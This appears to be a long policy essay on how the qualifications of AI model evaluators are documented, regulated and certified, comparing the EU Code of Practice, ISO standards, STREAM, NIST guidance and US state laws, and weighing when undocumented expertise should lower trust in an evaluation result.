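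The main European instrument is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues chaired the working groups behind its 2025 chapter on safety and security. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for what developers should report about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Several US states have passed laws on organisations that audit or verify AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), summarises these laws, and the state entries in the table are based on that summary.

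| Instrument | Whom it binds | Competence it calls for | What goes on record | Who checks | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Providers that sign it and whose models present systemic risk | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk | The provider's measures and processes, in a report to the AI Office | EU AI Office | In use; signing is voluntary |
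| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories that want accreditation | Whatever the laboratory specifies for each role that affects results | Those requirements, plus selection, training, supervision, authorisation and monitoring of staff | Accreditation bodies | In use; voluntary unless a law or client demands it |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Auditors who know both AI and management systems | Auditors' qualifications, training and experience | Accreditation bodies | Published in 2025; voluntary |
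| STREAM | Nobody | No minimum | Qualifications of answer-key authors and graders, and any grader training | Any reader who scores the report | Version 1; voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Nobody | No minimum in its announcement, which addresses technical staff | Methods and results | Nobody | Public draft of January 2026 |
| NAAIMES guidance | Nobody | No section on staff | Objectives, settings and changes to the protocol | Nobody | Published in July 2026; voluntary |
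| California SB 813 | Organisations that want state designation | "Expertise, independence, and documented methods" | Evidence that the applicant meets these conditions | Government Operations Agency | Enacted; designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | None in the summary | An entry in a state registry | Government Operations Agency | Enacted; registration by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | "Competent" and "financially independent" auditors | An annual audit | No designating authority specified | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
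| Connecticut HB 5222 | Volunteers in a pilot | Expert-led organisations | Assessments against the state's risk standards | Department of Consumer Protection | Enacted; up to five organisations |

### What the EU expects of evaluation teams

Appendix 3 of the Code applies to the full risk assessment that signatories carry out before they put a model on the market. The lighter tests they run at other points in a model's life don't have to meet its requirements. Evaluations under the appendix must be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Signatories must also elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers in their risk scenarios could.

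Evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The appendix lists three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or working in a related one.

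A suitable team for the network-attack evaluation might include a machine-learning engineer with relevant publications and a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) with three years' experience. Neither would need to have run an AI evaluation before, because only the second qualification on the list concerns evaluation itself, and a team can meet the standard without it.

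The rules for independent external evaluators are stricter on this point. They require evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk being evaluated and to be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". Evaluators also need suitable information security and, if they will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect those secrets. But the criteria do not specify how much experience is enough, and the signatory chooses the evaluator.

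The Code also covers the resources a competent team needs, including access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that lower the score. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum evaluation time for most risks and methods. If the signatory hires an external evaluator, it may rely on the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff.

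A signatory does not need an external evaluator in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the signatory has already found acceptable or which was on the market before the Code was published. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios or score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the signatory must have no other reason to think it riskier. This exemption therefore depends on the quality of other evaluations. For example, if a truncated context lowered the new model's scores, the exemption would be easier to claim.

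The second is when the signatory has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The search has to start early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. So a shortage of qualified evaluators doesn't by itself prevent a release.

Appendix 3 doesn't require signatories to record or publish each team member's qualifications. Signatories report their measures and processes to the AI Office, so the regulator may learn more about a team than the public does. The AI Act's duties have applied to providers since August 2025, whether or not they sign the Code, and the European Commission's power to enforce them was due to begin in August 2026. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met those duties.

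### What a laboratory has to keep on file

ISO/IEC 17025 lets each laboratory decide which qualifications its staff need, but the laboratory must document the education, qualifications, training, technical knowledge, skills and experience required for every function that influences results. It must also keep records of how it selects, trains, supervises and authorises staff, and of how it monitors their competence.

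Authorisation is for specific activities. A person might have permission to run a test but not to change the method, or to analyse results but not to approve the report. A laboratory that ran the network-attack evaluation could, for example, set requirements like these:

| Activity | Possible requirement | Possible evidence on file |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks | Three years of testing company networks for weaknesses | Employment history and an expert's review of an earlier set of tasks |
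| Eliciting the model's abilities | Recovery of at least 80 per cent of the hidden performance of two password-locked practice models | Dates and scores |
| Grading attack plans | Sensitivity and specificity of at least 90 per cent on labelled plans, checked every six months | Results of each check |
| Approving the report | Three earlier reports prepared under supervision | A signed authorisation |

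Only the first of these requirements concerns information usually found on a CV, while the others cover what a person has shown they can do. The laboratory has to repeat some of the checks because skills can lapse and models change.

An accreditation body's assessors can inspect these files, question staff and watch them work. Clients normally see much less. The test report must identify who authorised it but need not list that person's qualifications. Accreditation therefore lets readers rely on the assessors instead of judging each staff member themselves.

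It also covers only the tests for which the laboratory has shown competence. Kalkar and colleagues cite the standard and make the related point that a method may be unable to support a claim even if the evaluator applies it properly. For example, complete records of staff qualifications would not make 40 single-machine tasks a good measure of attacks on defended company networks.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to develop or run AI responsibly. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to define the competence their auditors need and to keep records of their auditors' qualifications, training and experience.

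Such an auditor might check that a developer has a procedure for testing its models, assigns someone to carry it out and acts on the results. The auditor would not normally rerun the tests. A certificate for the developer's management system is therefore not evidence that the model solved 12 tasks or that the tasks were well chosen.

### Reporting who wrote and graded the test

STREAM is unusual in calling for evaluators' qualifications to be reported publicly. To develop it, McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and drew up 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results. A report gets one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only the stated minimum, and nothing otherwise.

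Three of the criteria require the report to give qualifications. For an answer key or grading rubric, the report must describe the authors' qualifications and affiliations. If the developer used a public benchmark without changing it, naming the benchmark and its designers' institutions is enough. For human graders, the report must at least give their specific qualifications, such as a PhD in microbiology, and any institutional affiliation. For full credit, it must also state the number of graders and how the evaluator recruited them, and it should mention any training they received. If the developer checked an AI grader against experts, the report must give the number of experts and their qualifications. The report can leave out details that are likely to identify individual graders.

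McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting about graders. It describes five graders with microbiology PhDs who were recruited through a network of experts and each received a two-hour training session with practice examples. They were paid but had no continuing conflict of interest. The degrees show that the graders knew the subject, the training shows that they shared an understanding of the rubric, and the payment and affiliations help the reader look for bias.

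The standard has no criterion for the qualifications of the people who wrote the prompts, chose the tools or ran the model. The report must describe the elicitation techniques, but not who applied them. This is a significant gap because prompt choices can change a score considerably, as the institutes' SQuAD2.0 results showed.

A report can also score well without describing anyone's qualifications. When people graded the answers and the report includes a human baseline (people's score on the same test), 23 of the 28 criteria apply. A report that omitted the qualifications of both the answer-key authors and the graders, but satisfied every other applicable criterion, would still earn 21 of 23 points, or 91 per cent.

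McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard rates the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A developer that reported using first-year students as graders would get the same credit as one that reported using experienced virologists, so the reader has to decide whether the graders were suitable. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly straightforward.

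The standard allows developers to omit details that are too sensitive to publish if they give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. An evaluator could use the same arrangement for staff whose names or employers must stay secret. For example, the institute could confirm, without naming their employers, that two of the people who chose the network-attack tasks had worked in offensive security.

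### What researchers recommend

*Evaluation Cards* reviews what researchers think evaluators should document. Two reviewers extracted 730 items, mostly recommendations and warnings, from 52 papers published between 2020 and 2025, and assigned each item to one or more stages of an evaluation. The most common stage was reporting and transparency, with 44 per cent of the items. Human evaluation, which includes recruiting annotators and using expert judgement, accounted for 9 per cent.

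Under the checklist that came out of the review, evaluators should describe how they trained or calibrated the judges (the people or models that grade outputs), how they kept the scoring consistent and whether the judges knew which system had produced each answer. For human judges, they should also explain recruitment, payment, consent and agreement between raters.

Under other items, the evaluator should state who built the evaluation, who ran it and which experts helped design the tasks or rubrics. The checklist also includes a positionality statement, in which designers and users describe social, cultural, political or ideological commitments that could have affected their choices. It has no item on the education, experience or training of whoever ran the evaluation. An evaluator could answer the question about who ran it with "a commercial testing company", which gives the reader no way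 to judge that company's skill.

*Evaluation Cards* interprets the emphasis on reporting as a sign that researchers attribute weak evaluations more to poor disclosure than to poor practice. That could also explain why the papers offer more on describing a procedure than on the skills needed to carry it out. But the review only searched databases up to mid-2025, and it excluded the newer literature on testing agents, which requires evaluators to manage tools, networks and long runs. The checklist is also still a starting point for a Delphi process, in which experts respond to proposals over several rounds, and not an agreed standard.

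### Guidance centred on procedure

The best-known public guidance on running automated evaluations, NIST's draft AI 800-2, concentrates on the steps to follow: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and third-party evaluators. In announcing it, NIST also suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or resources.

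The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. The July guidance from NAAIMES still links to the initial public draft, which suggests that NIST had not published a final version by then. Both documents are voluntary and set no penalty for evaluators who ignore them.

NAAIMES writes for third-party evaluators, including new ones, and expects automated evaluations to be among the first they run. Its guidance runs from defining the objective to debugging the code, with no separate section on staff. Part of the reason may be its narrow scope, which excludes the kinds of work in which an evaluator's own judgement matters most. It leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards), expert assessment of specialised work, studies of whether AI helps people carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. It refers readers elsewhere for the additional problems of testing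 agents.

Some steps within that scope still need an expert. When a benchmark is only indirectly related to the evaluator's objective, NAAIMES recommends using threat models and subject-matter expertise to connect the two. For the network-attack evaluation, someone has to explain why finding hidden flags is evidence about attacks on real companies. The guidance also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what is easy to score instead of what they care about. An evaluator who knows nothing about attacks could miss that problem even after documenting every setting correctly.

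### What the US state laws require

Illinois is the only state in Kalkar and colleagues' summary that requires developers to be audited. From 2028, large frontier developers must have their catastrophic-risk assessments independently audited every year. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the summary lists no authority that designates them. If nobody approves auditors in advance, a developer could choose one whose competence is questioned only after a dispute or an accident.

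By contrast, under California's SB 813, the state will decide which organisations qualify as independent verification organisations, but developers and users of AI don't have to hire one. Applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. This gives the Government Operations Agency a reason to ask about staff, but the agency must still decide how much expertise is enough. AB 1405 adds a registry of AI auditors. Registration shows that someone works as an auditor, but it is weak evidence of skill unless the state also tests for it.

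Companies that pass verification under Connecticut's pilot can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which gives them a practical reason to volunteer. A court might therefore have to decide how much weight to give a verifier's findings, and the parties could argue about the verifier's qualifications. Virginia has so far only commissioned a study of whether verification organisations would be useful.

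Other proposals would go further. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would let the state revoke an organisation's licence if its methods became obsolete. A federal bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. It would also have CAISI develop evaluation frameworks and standards. Kalkar and colleagues observe that many of the bills acknowledge the lack of standards for assessing AI systems or the organisations that verify them, and draw on existing guidance instead.

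### Proposals to test and certify evaluators

Legislators can't yet require AI evaluators to be certified, because nobody issues the certificates. Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions needed to accredit or certify evaluators exist yet, and therefore propose introducing the requirements in stages.

At first, a designating body would check technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and documented quality management, all of which it can already verify. A small consultancy could meet the quality management requirement with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of a compliance department. Designation would cover particular kinds of work, so an organisation approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms would need separate approval to test whether a model can attack company networks.

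Later, individual evaluators would earn a professional certificate. Kalkar and colleagues suggest modelling it on those issued by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, one of which must be renewed every two years. An organisation's designation would then depend on whether its staff held current certificates, and an outside body would have to accredit the certifier. The designating body should not conduct evaluations itself, because it would then have a stake in its own decisions.

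Certification would include proficiency tests like those used in forensic science. Where possible, the organiser would disguise some test cases as ordinary work. People may take more care when they know they are being tested, so disguised cases give a better idea of their usual performance. The organiser would have to follow ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for bodies that run proficiency tests.

Graders would be easiest to test this way, because a supervisor can hide items with known scores in their normal queue. Disguising a whole evaluation would be much harder. A developer would have to submit an altered model as if it were a real product, and the evaluator might spend the EU's suggested 20 business days on it. An unfamiliar model with no commercial purpose would also look suspicious to independent evaluators with only a few large clients.

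Kalkar and colleagues would also have the designating body review finished evaluations. It would choose some at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. Evaluators would have to redo unsupported analyses at their own expense, and they would receive no new assignments after serious or repeated faults. Through these reviews, the body could catch a qualified evaluator who had become careless, which it could not do by checking certificates alone.

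All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also work for Humane Intelligence. They therefore know the field well, but such a scheme would approve and help to fund organisations in their own sector. Their paper proposes a design for institutions and does not test whether certified evaluators produce better results.

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance also treats professional certification or registration as a goal. The government plans for a group of interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills and competencies, which a certification scheme could later use. The roadmap is a policy plan, so it does not oblige evaluators to obtain qualifications or disclose any they have.

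### What evaluators disclose now

The evidence about current disclosure is mostly indirect. McCaslin and colleagues found that model reports often omit basic details of method. They also cite developers who described a model as better than the average human without defining the expertise of the people they compared it with. If a report doesn't describe the people who set its baseline, a reader cannot tell whether the model outperformed practising virologists or biology students.

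*Evaluation Cards* audited public records and found that documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7 per cent complete. This figure covers many kinds of information and doesn't measure how many evaluators disclose their qualifications, but it suggests that a new field for staff training would often be left empty.

Some researchers describe their graders clearly. *Beyond Case Law*, for example, describes its two non-specialist graders, so readers can judge whether they were suitable. Readers could not do so if the paper had mentioned only "human review".

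An evaluator's affiliations can matter as much as their degrees. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and their contractors. Many of these evaluators share professional networks and hold similar views about which risks are serious. A report that listed only their PhDs would omit this possible source of bias. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest that evaluators should not assess a company in which they or their immediate family own shares, and that verification organisations should not sell advice to the companies they assess.

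Developers still decide most of the terms on which outsiders test their models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their companies with privileges similar to those of employees. This could solve some access problems, but Kalkar and colleagues report that there have already been disagreements over publishing the findings. If evaluators can't publish freely, readers may have to rely on the developer's account of both the findings and the evaluators.

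Documenting evaluators' qualifications takes little writing. STREAM's example of good reporting about graders is three sentences long, and STREAM found that a few sentences were enough for many of its other criteria. Verifying such a description would take more work. A reader could look up a published author, but would need an employer, a certifier or another trusted body to confirm an anonymous grader's experience.

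## Should a result be doubted when its evaluators' qualifications are undocumented?

Evaluation reports often give very little information about who carried out the evaluation. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on frontier model evaluations, produced by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and 2025. Twelve gave some information about the evaluators' expertise, and only three described their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations. The eight reports with nothing on expertise included one each from Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AISI, all of which specialise in testing models. Apollo's report got full marks for describing what it tested and how.

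The absence of information about evaluators' qualifications is weak evidence that a result is wrong, because careful evaluators also leave it out. Readers may still be worse off without it, though people in the field disagree about how much.

### The case for documentation

Staufer and colleagues consider basic information about expertise essential for every type of evaluation, because readers can't otherwise judge whether the evaluators had the necessary skills. The argument is most convincing for decisions that the logs don't record. In the network-attack evaluation, the logs contain every command the model issued, but not the tasks that someone considered and rejected, the prompting technique that nobody thought of, or the reason the team stopped tuning after two days. A web developer and a penetration tester could both produce tidy logs, even if only the tester would have known that two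 days was too short.

Evaluators can make some of these decisions visible by listing the tasks they rejected, recording failed prompts (an item on AISI's checklist), and running a positive control. These steps help, but a list of failed attempts omits anything the evaluators didn't think to try, and a positive control tests only the skills it covers.

Readers also can't repeat many of the tests that matter most. Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would use up to 20 billion tokens. A developer whose model gave good advice on growing a pathogen won't publish the answers. Readers then have to take someone's word for the result, so they have reason to ask who that person is. A trusted body could inspect the records for them, which would be better evidence than any CV, but readers would still need to know whether its staff could recognise a bad biology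 test.

The remaining argument is that people who don't know the field may not notice a missing check. Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, made a similar point in an interview for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022). She feared that some people working on AI ethics were "technically quite competent" but naive enough to be misled by a narrow audit. Similarly, a good programmer could run all 40 network-attack tasks perfectly without noticing that none of the machines had a defender.

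An outsider who understands intrusions could still read the task list, notice the omission and object, regardless of who wrote the list. But this requires the evaluator to publish the tasks and an informed critic to read them. Evaluators often keep tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and then the people who made the omission may be the only ones able to spot it.

### The case against

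Opponents of documentation rely on the same openness. One of the ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed, a developer of evaluations, mentioned a belief that technical details are enough to indicate an evaluation's quality. There are good reasons for this belief. A reference solution can expose a broken scorer whether a professor or a student wrote it. Reading the team's CVs would not have revealed the mistake in Singapore's GSM8K score.

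Inspection is hard to rely on because few readers will work through thousands of transcripts. Even those who do can find a fault in the code more easily than they can notice a missing test.

A second objection is that credentials are a poor guide to skill in such a young field. Microsoft's German subsidiary raised it in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a statement on the EU's code that it sent to the German economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). Microsoft argues that qualifications such as a PhD describe one kind of assessor, and that there is no evidence they make a difference. In a large company, it points out, researchers may devise an evaluation and security engineers may run it. Microsoft also says that expert external assessors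 are scarce, and asks for any criteria to stay optional until verifiable standards exist.

Microsoft is right that the evidence is thin, but it sells AI products and so had an interest in lighter rules. Its proposal would encourage outside assessment only if, among other conditions, the provider can find "qualified external assessors", so someone would still have to decide who is qualified. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, wanted stricter rules. Its entry in the register, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), asks for the Code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties, but does not define "qualified".

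Much of this dispute is about requiring particular qualifications, rather than requiring evaluators to describe the ones they have. If a PhD is a weak proxy for competence, readers who are told about it can give it little weight. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could hold back progress in evaluation, but they also recommend documenting how the evaluator found and vetted the experts who probe a model.

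The objection about newcomers is harder to answer. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people who carried out algorithmic audits or did related work, and 75 of them ranked formal accreditation of auditors last among their regulatory priorities. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommend considering accreditation, but warn that it could become a rubber stamp or lock out independent researchers, community groups and investigative journalists. They have good reason to worry about excluding journalists, since ProPublica, a news organisation, showed that a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) likewise calls audits by researchers and civil society vital.

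Established firms could meet such requirements much more easily than a group of three researchers, because they can spread the cost of certificates over many contracts. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes algorithmic auditing as a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. Kalkar and colleagues report that the consulting firm Accenture has already entered AI evaluation through a partnership with Anthropic.

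Describing a team, by contrast, takes a few sentences, and ProPublica's reporters could have described theirs without holding a certificate. But Staufer and colleagues concede that thorough reporting is a burden on small organisations. A description can also become an entry requirement once clients start using it to choose evaluators. The survey is an imperfect guide to current opinion because it predates most evaluations of large language models and only 56 of its respondents had taken part in an audit.

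Finally, naming staff could put them at risk. Someone who has tested whether a model helps with pathogens or intrusions knows things that criminals would like to learn, and criminals could use a published name to find that person. This is a good reason to withhold names, but it hardly justifies withholding qualifications. Staufer and colleagues suggest giving anonymised information about the whole team. In a very small field, even a description such as "a virologist formerly at a national laboratory" might identify someone, in which case the evaluator could use the private confirmation that STREAM allows.

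### What the records leave open

Most of these arguments come down to one question. Once a reader knows the records and the control results, does knowing who ran the evaluation still change how far the reader should believe it? If *R* stands for the records and control results and *Q* for the evaluators' qualifications, the qualifications still matter when

$$P(\text{sound} \mid R, Q) \neq P(\text{sound} \mid R)$$

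Suppose that a share *f* of evaluations have a serious fault, and that the records and controls reveal a share *d* of those faults without ever raising a false alarm. If the records look clean, the probability of a hidden fault is

$$\frac{f(1-d)}{1-fd}$$

The table uses invented figures. Qualified evaluators make a serious mistake in 20 per cent of evaluations and unqualified ones in 50 per cent. The last column is for a reader who doesn't know which kind ran the evaluation and considers both equally likely.

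| Share of faults that the records reveal | Hidden fault, qualified | Hidden fault, unqualified | Hidden fault, undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| 20% | 17% | 44% | 30% |
| 95% | 1% | 5% | 3% |

How much more a reader should doubt a result when the evaluators' qualifications are undocumented depends on how much the records would show. If the records reveal little, learning that the evaluators were qualified lowers the probability of a hidden fault from 30 to 17 per cent. If the records reveal nearly everything, the probability falls from about 3 to 1 per cent, which will rarely change a decision.

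The table is too favourable to unqualified evaluators because it assumes that records reveal the same share of faults whoever produced them. Someone who has never heard of a fault is unlikely to run the control that would expose it. If the records of unqualified teams revealed only 60 per cent of their faults, the 5 per cent in the bottom row would become 29 per cent. Readers should therefore look at which faults the controls could have caught, since a long list of passed checks may omit the important one.

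### Five kinds of evaluation

Staufer and colleagues want expertise documented for every kind of evaluation. Comparing five kinds suggests that documentation matters much more for some than for others. The answers in the table are based on reasoning, and the few relevant findings are cited in the text below.

| Evaluation | What an outsider can check | Does it still matter who ran it? |
|---|---|---|
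| Automated multiple-choice test with public questions and code | Nearly everything, by running it again | Hardly |
| Agentic task with open transcripts | What the model did, but not what the evaluator failed to try | Little if the model succeeded, more if it failed |
| Expert-graded biology test | The rubric and agreement figures, but often not the answers | Yes, especially who wrote the key and graded the answers |
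| Open-ended probing by experts | At most, what the experts tried | A great deal if they found nothing |
| Confidential test reported only in summary | Almost nothing | Yes, along with who paid and what access they had |

A reader who doubts the multiple-choice score can run the questions again and compare. The qualifications of the people who wrote the questions matter more than those of the people who ran them, but the answer key still needs checking even when experts wrote the questions, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. If the evaluator also claims that the model knows no dangerous biology, a biologist can read the questions and decide whether they cover enough.

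When the transcripts of an agentic task are open, the importance of the evaluator's qualifications depends on whether the model succeeded. If the model breaks into the machine and the transcript shows how, knowing the evaluator's background adds almost nothing to the evidence. If the model fails, the qualifications matter more, because the result depends on how well the evaluator elicited the model's abilities. AuditBench showed how much the use of a tool can matter, but not whether people with better credentials use tools better. Reporting a positive control with a model that barely has the skill would settle much of the doubt about a failure, and readers would then need to know less about the staff.

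In the biology test, the scores depend on the graders' judgment. Readers usually can't regrade the answers, because the answers may be hazardous. High agreement between two graders doesn't help much if both learned the same mistake. *What Users Cannot See* compares lay and expert raters and provides the nearest evidence that expertise matters here, though it comes from another field. The graders' degrees matter much less if the report gives each grader's accuracy on hidden items with known answers, but the qualifications of whoever wrote those answers still matter.

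In open-ended probing, an expert has no fixed tasks. She tries to get dangerous help from a model and follows whatever looks promising. Her qualifications hardly matter if she succeeds and someone confirms that the advice works. But a failure shows only that this person, with this much time and access, found nothing, and readers can't interpret that without knowing who she is. Staufer and colleagues single out this kind of work as needing adversarial skill and security expertise. Paskov and colleagues recommend that the report state the level and duration of the experts' access and how the evaluator vetted them. An undocumented team should worry a reader most in open-ended probing, even if every transcript is public.

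Readers of the confidential test's result don't have the records, so they are in the top row of the table of hidden faults, where qualifications make the largest difference. They are also the least able to verify those qualifications. A developer could truthfully report that three PhDs had found no serious risk while leaving out that they had two days and a heavily filtered model. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report and records to an oversight body, and giving the public a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. Readers could then ask whether the body had examined the records, which is easier to establish than the evaluators' competence.

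### Independence and access

The example of the three PhDs involves two problems that qualifications don't solve. Competent evaluators may have a reason to ignore problems, and honest, competent evaluators may not get to see enough. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites precedents for both from fields other than AI. Some auditors were compromised because the company they audited selected, paid or employed them, and others struggled to get access.

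Expert evaluators can still be biased. Kalkar and colleagues cite forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because even skilled, well-meaning examiners could be biased. They conclude that evaluation schemes should expect and manage bias, and should not treat professional credentials or a separate organisation as sufficient protection.

Independent auditors often have less access to the systems they audit. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, none of the auditors who worked inside the companies they audited lacked necessary access to data or technical details, while 58 per cent of contractors and 50 per cent of fully independent auditors did. The groups were small, with at most 16 people each, but the pattern is what one would expect, since the people with the best access to a system usually work for its owner.

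A qualified auditor may also lose control of the findings. O'Neil's company audited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Giving the auditors a right to publish might have prevented that, but hiring better-qualified ones would not have.

Evaluation reports leave out evaluators' independence, access and resources even more often than their expertise. Of the 20 reports reviewed in *Audit Cards*, only 3 gave details of how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details mostly concerned the people hired for human baselines. Only 7 specified the evaluators' access or resources. A reader would often learn more from "we had four days, safeguards were on, and the developer could veto publication" than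 from a list of the evaluators' degrees.

Independent evaluators still need to be competent, because a group with no ties to the industry can write a poor prompt and report that a model is harmless. When evaluators have too little access, Kalkar and colleagues want them to be free to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Otherwise a developer could benefit from withholding information, because limited access makes problems harder to find.

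### Four ways to show competence

An evaluator who accepts that readers need some evidence of competence can provide it in several ways.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual credentials | That a person once completed certain training or work | Uncertain link to skill at evaluation, and a risk to staff if named |
| Description of the team | Whether it included the necessary kinds of expertise, and in which roles | Easy to write vaguely and hard to verify |
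| Performance on blind cases | Recent skill at a particular task | Available for only some tasks, and expensive |
| Accreditation of the organisation | That an outside body has inspected its methods and staff | Can become a formality, and may favour large firms |

A grader's performance on blind cases is the most direct evidence of competence, and it can be stronger evidence than a qualification. Suppose that half of all graders are competent, and that 70 per cent of competent graders and 40 per cent of the others have a relevant PhD. Learning that a grader has a PhD raises the probability of competence from 50 to 64 per cent. Now suppose that the evaluator instead gives the grader ten attack plans, each with a known fault. A competent grader has a 90 per cent chance of catching each fault, and any other grader has a 60 per cent chance. If the grader catches nine of the ten, the probability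 of competence is about 91 per cent. Learning that the grader also has a PhD raises it only to about 94 per cent.

These figures are invented too, and a real degree might be worth more or less, but they show why a reader with the results of a good blind test can mostly ignore the degree. The test should include faulty plans, sound plans, and cases where the right answer is that nobody can tell. This last group is needed because Kalkar and colleagues count recognising weak evidence among the skills an experienced evaluator should be able to demonstrate.

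Blind tests show little about how well a team chooses tasks for a new danger, so a description of the team is the sensible minimum for that work. *Audit Cards* contains a checklist of suitable questions about knowledge of the field, experience with similar systems, accreditations and any training for the evaluation. For the network-attack evaluation, the team might report that two penetration testers with at least five years' experience chose the tasks, and that an engineer who had run four earlier evaluations wrote the prompts. This is more useful than the team's CVs because it connects each skill with the decision that needed it, and it doesn't name anyone.

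Individual credentials are the weakest of the four when they stand alone. They are still worth giving when the result rests entirely on one person's judgement, as in open-ended probing, or when a newcomer has nothing else to show. A newcomer should be free to offer a blind test result instead, because accepting either would exclude far fewer capable people than requiring a PhD.

Accreditation is useful for confidential tests because the assessors can see material withheld from readers. It is less useful for a public benchmark, where it would mostly add cost. Since nobody yet accredits AI evaluators as such, a government institute or another body with access would for now have to examine confidential tests one at a time.
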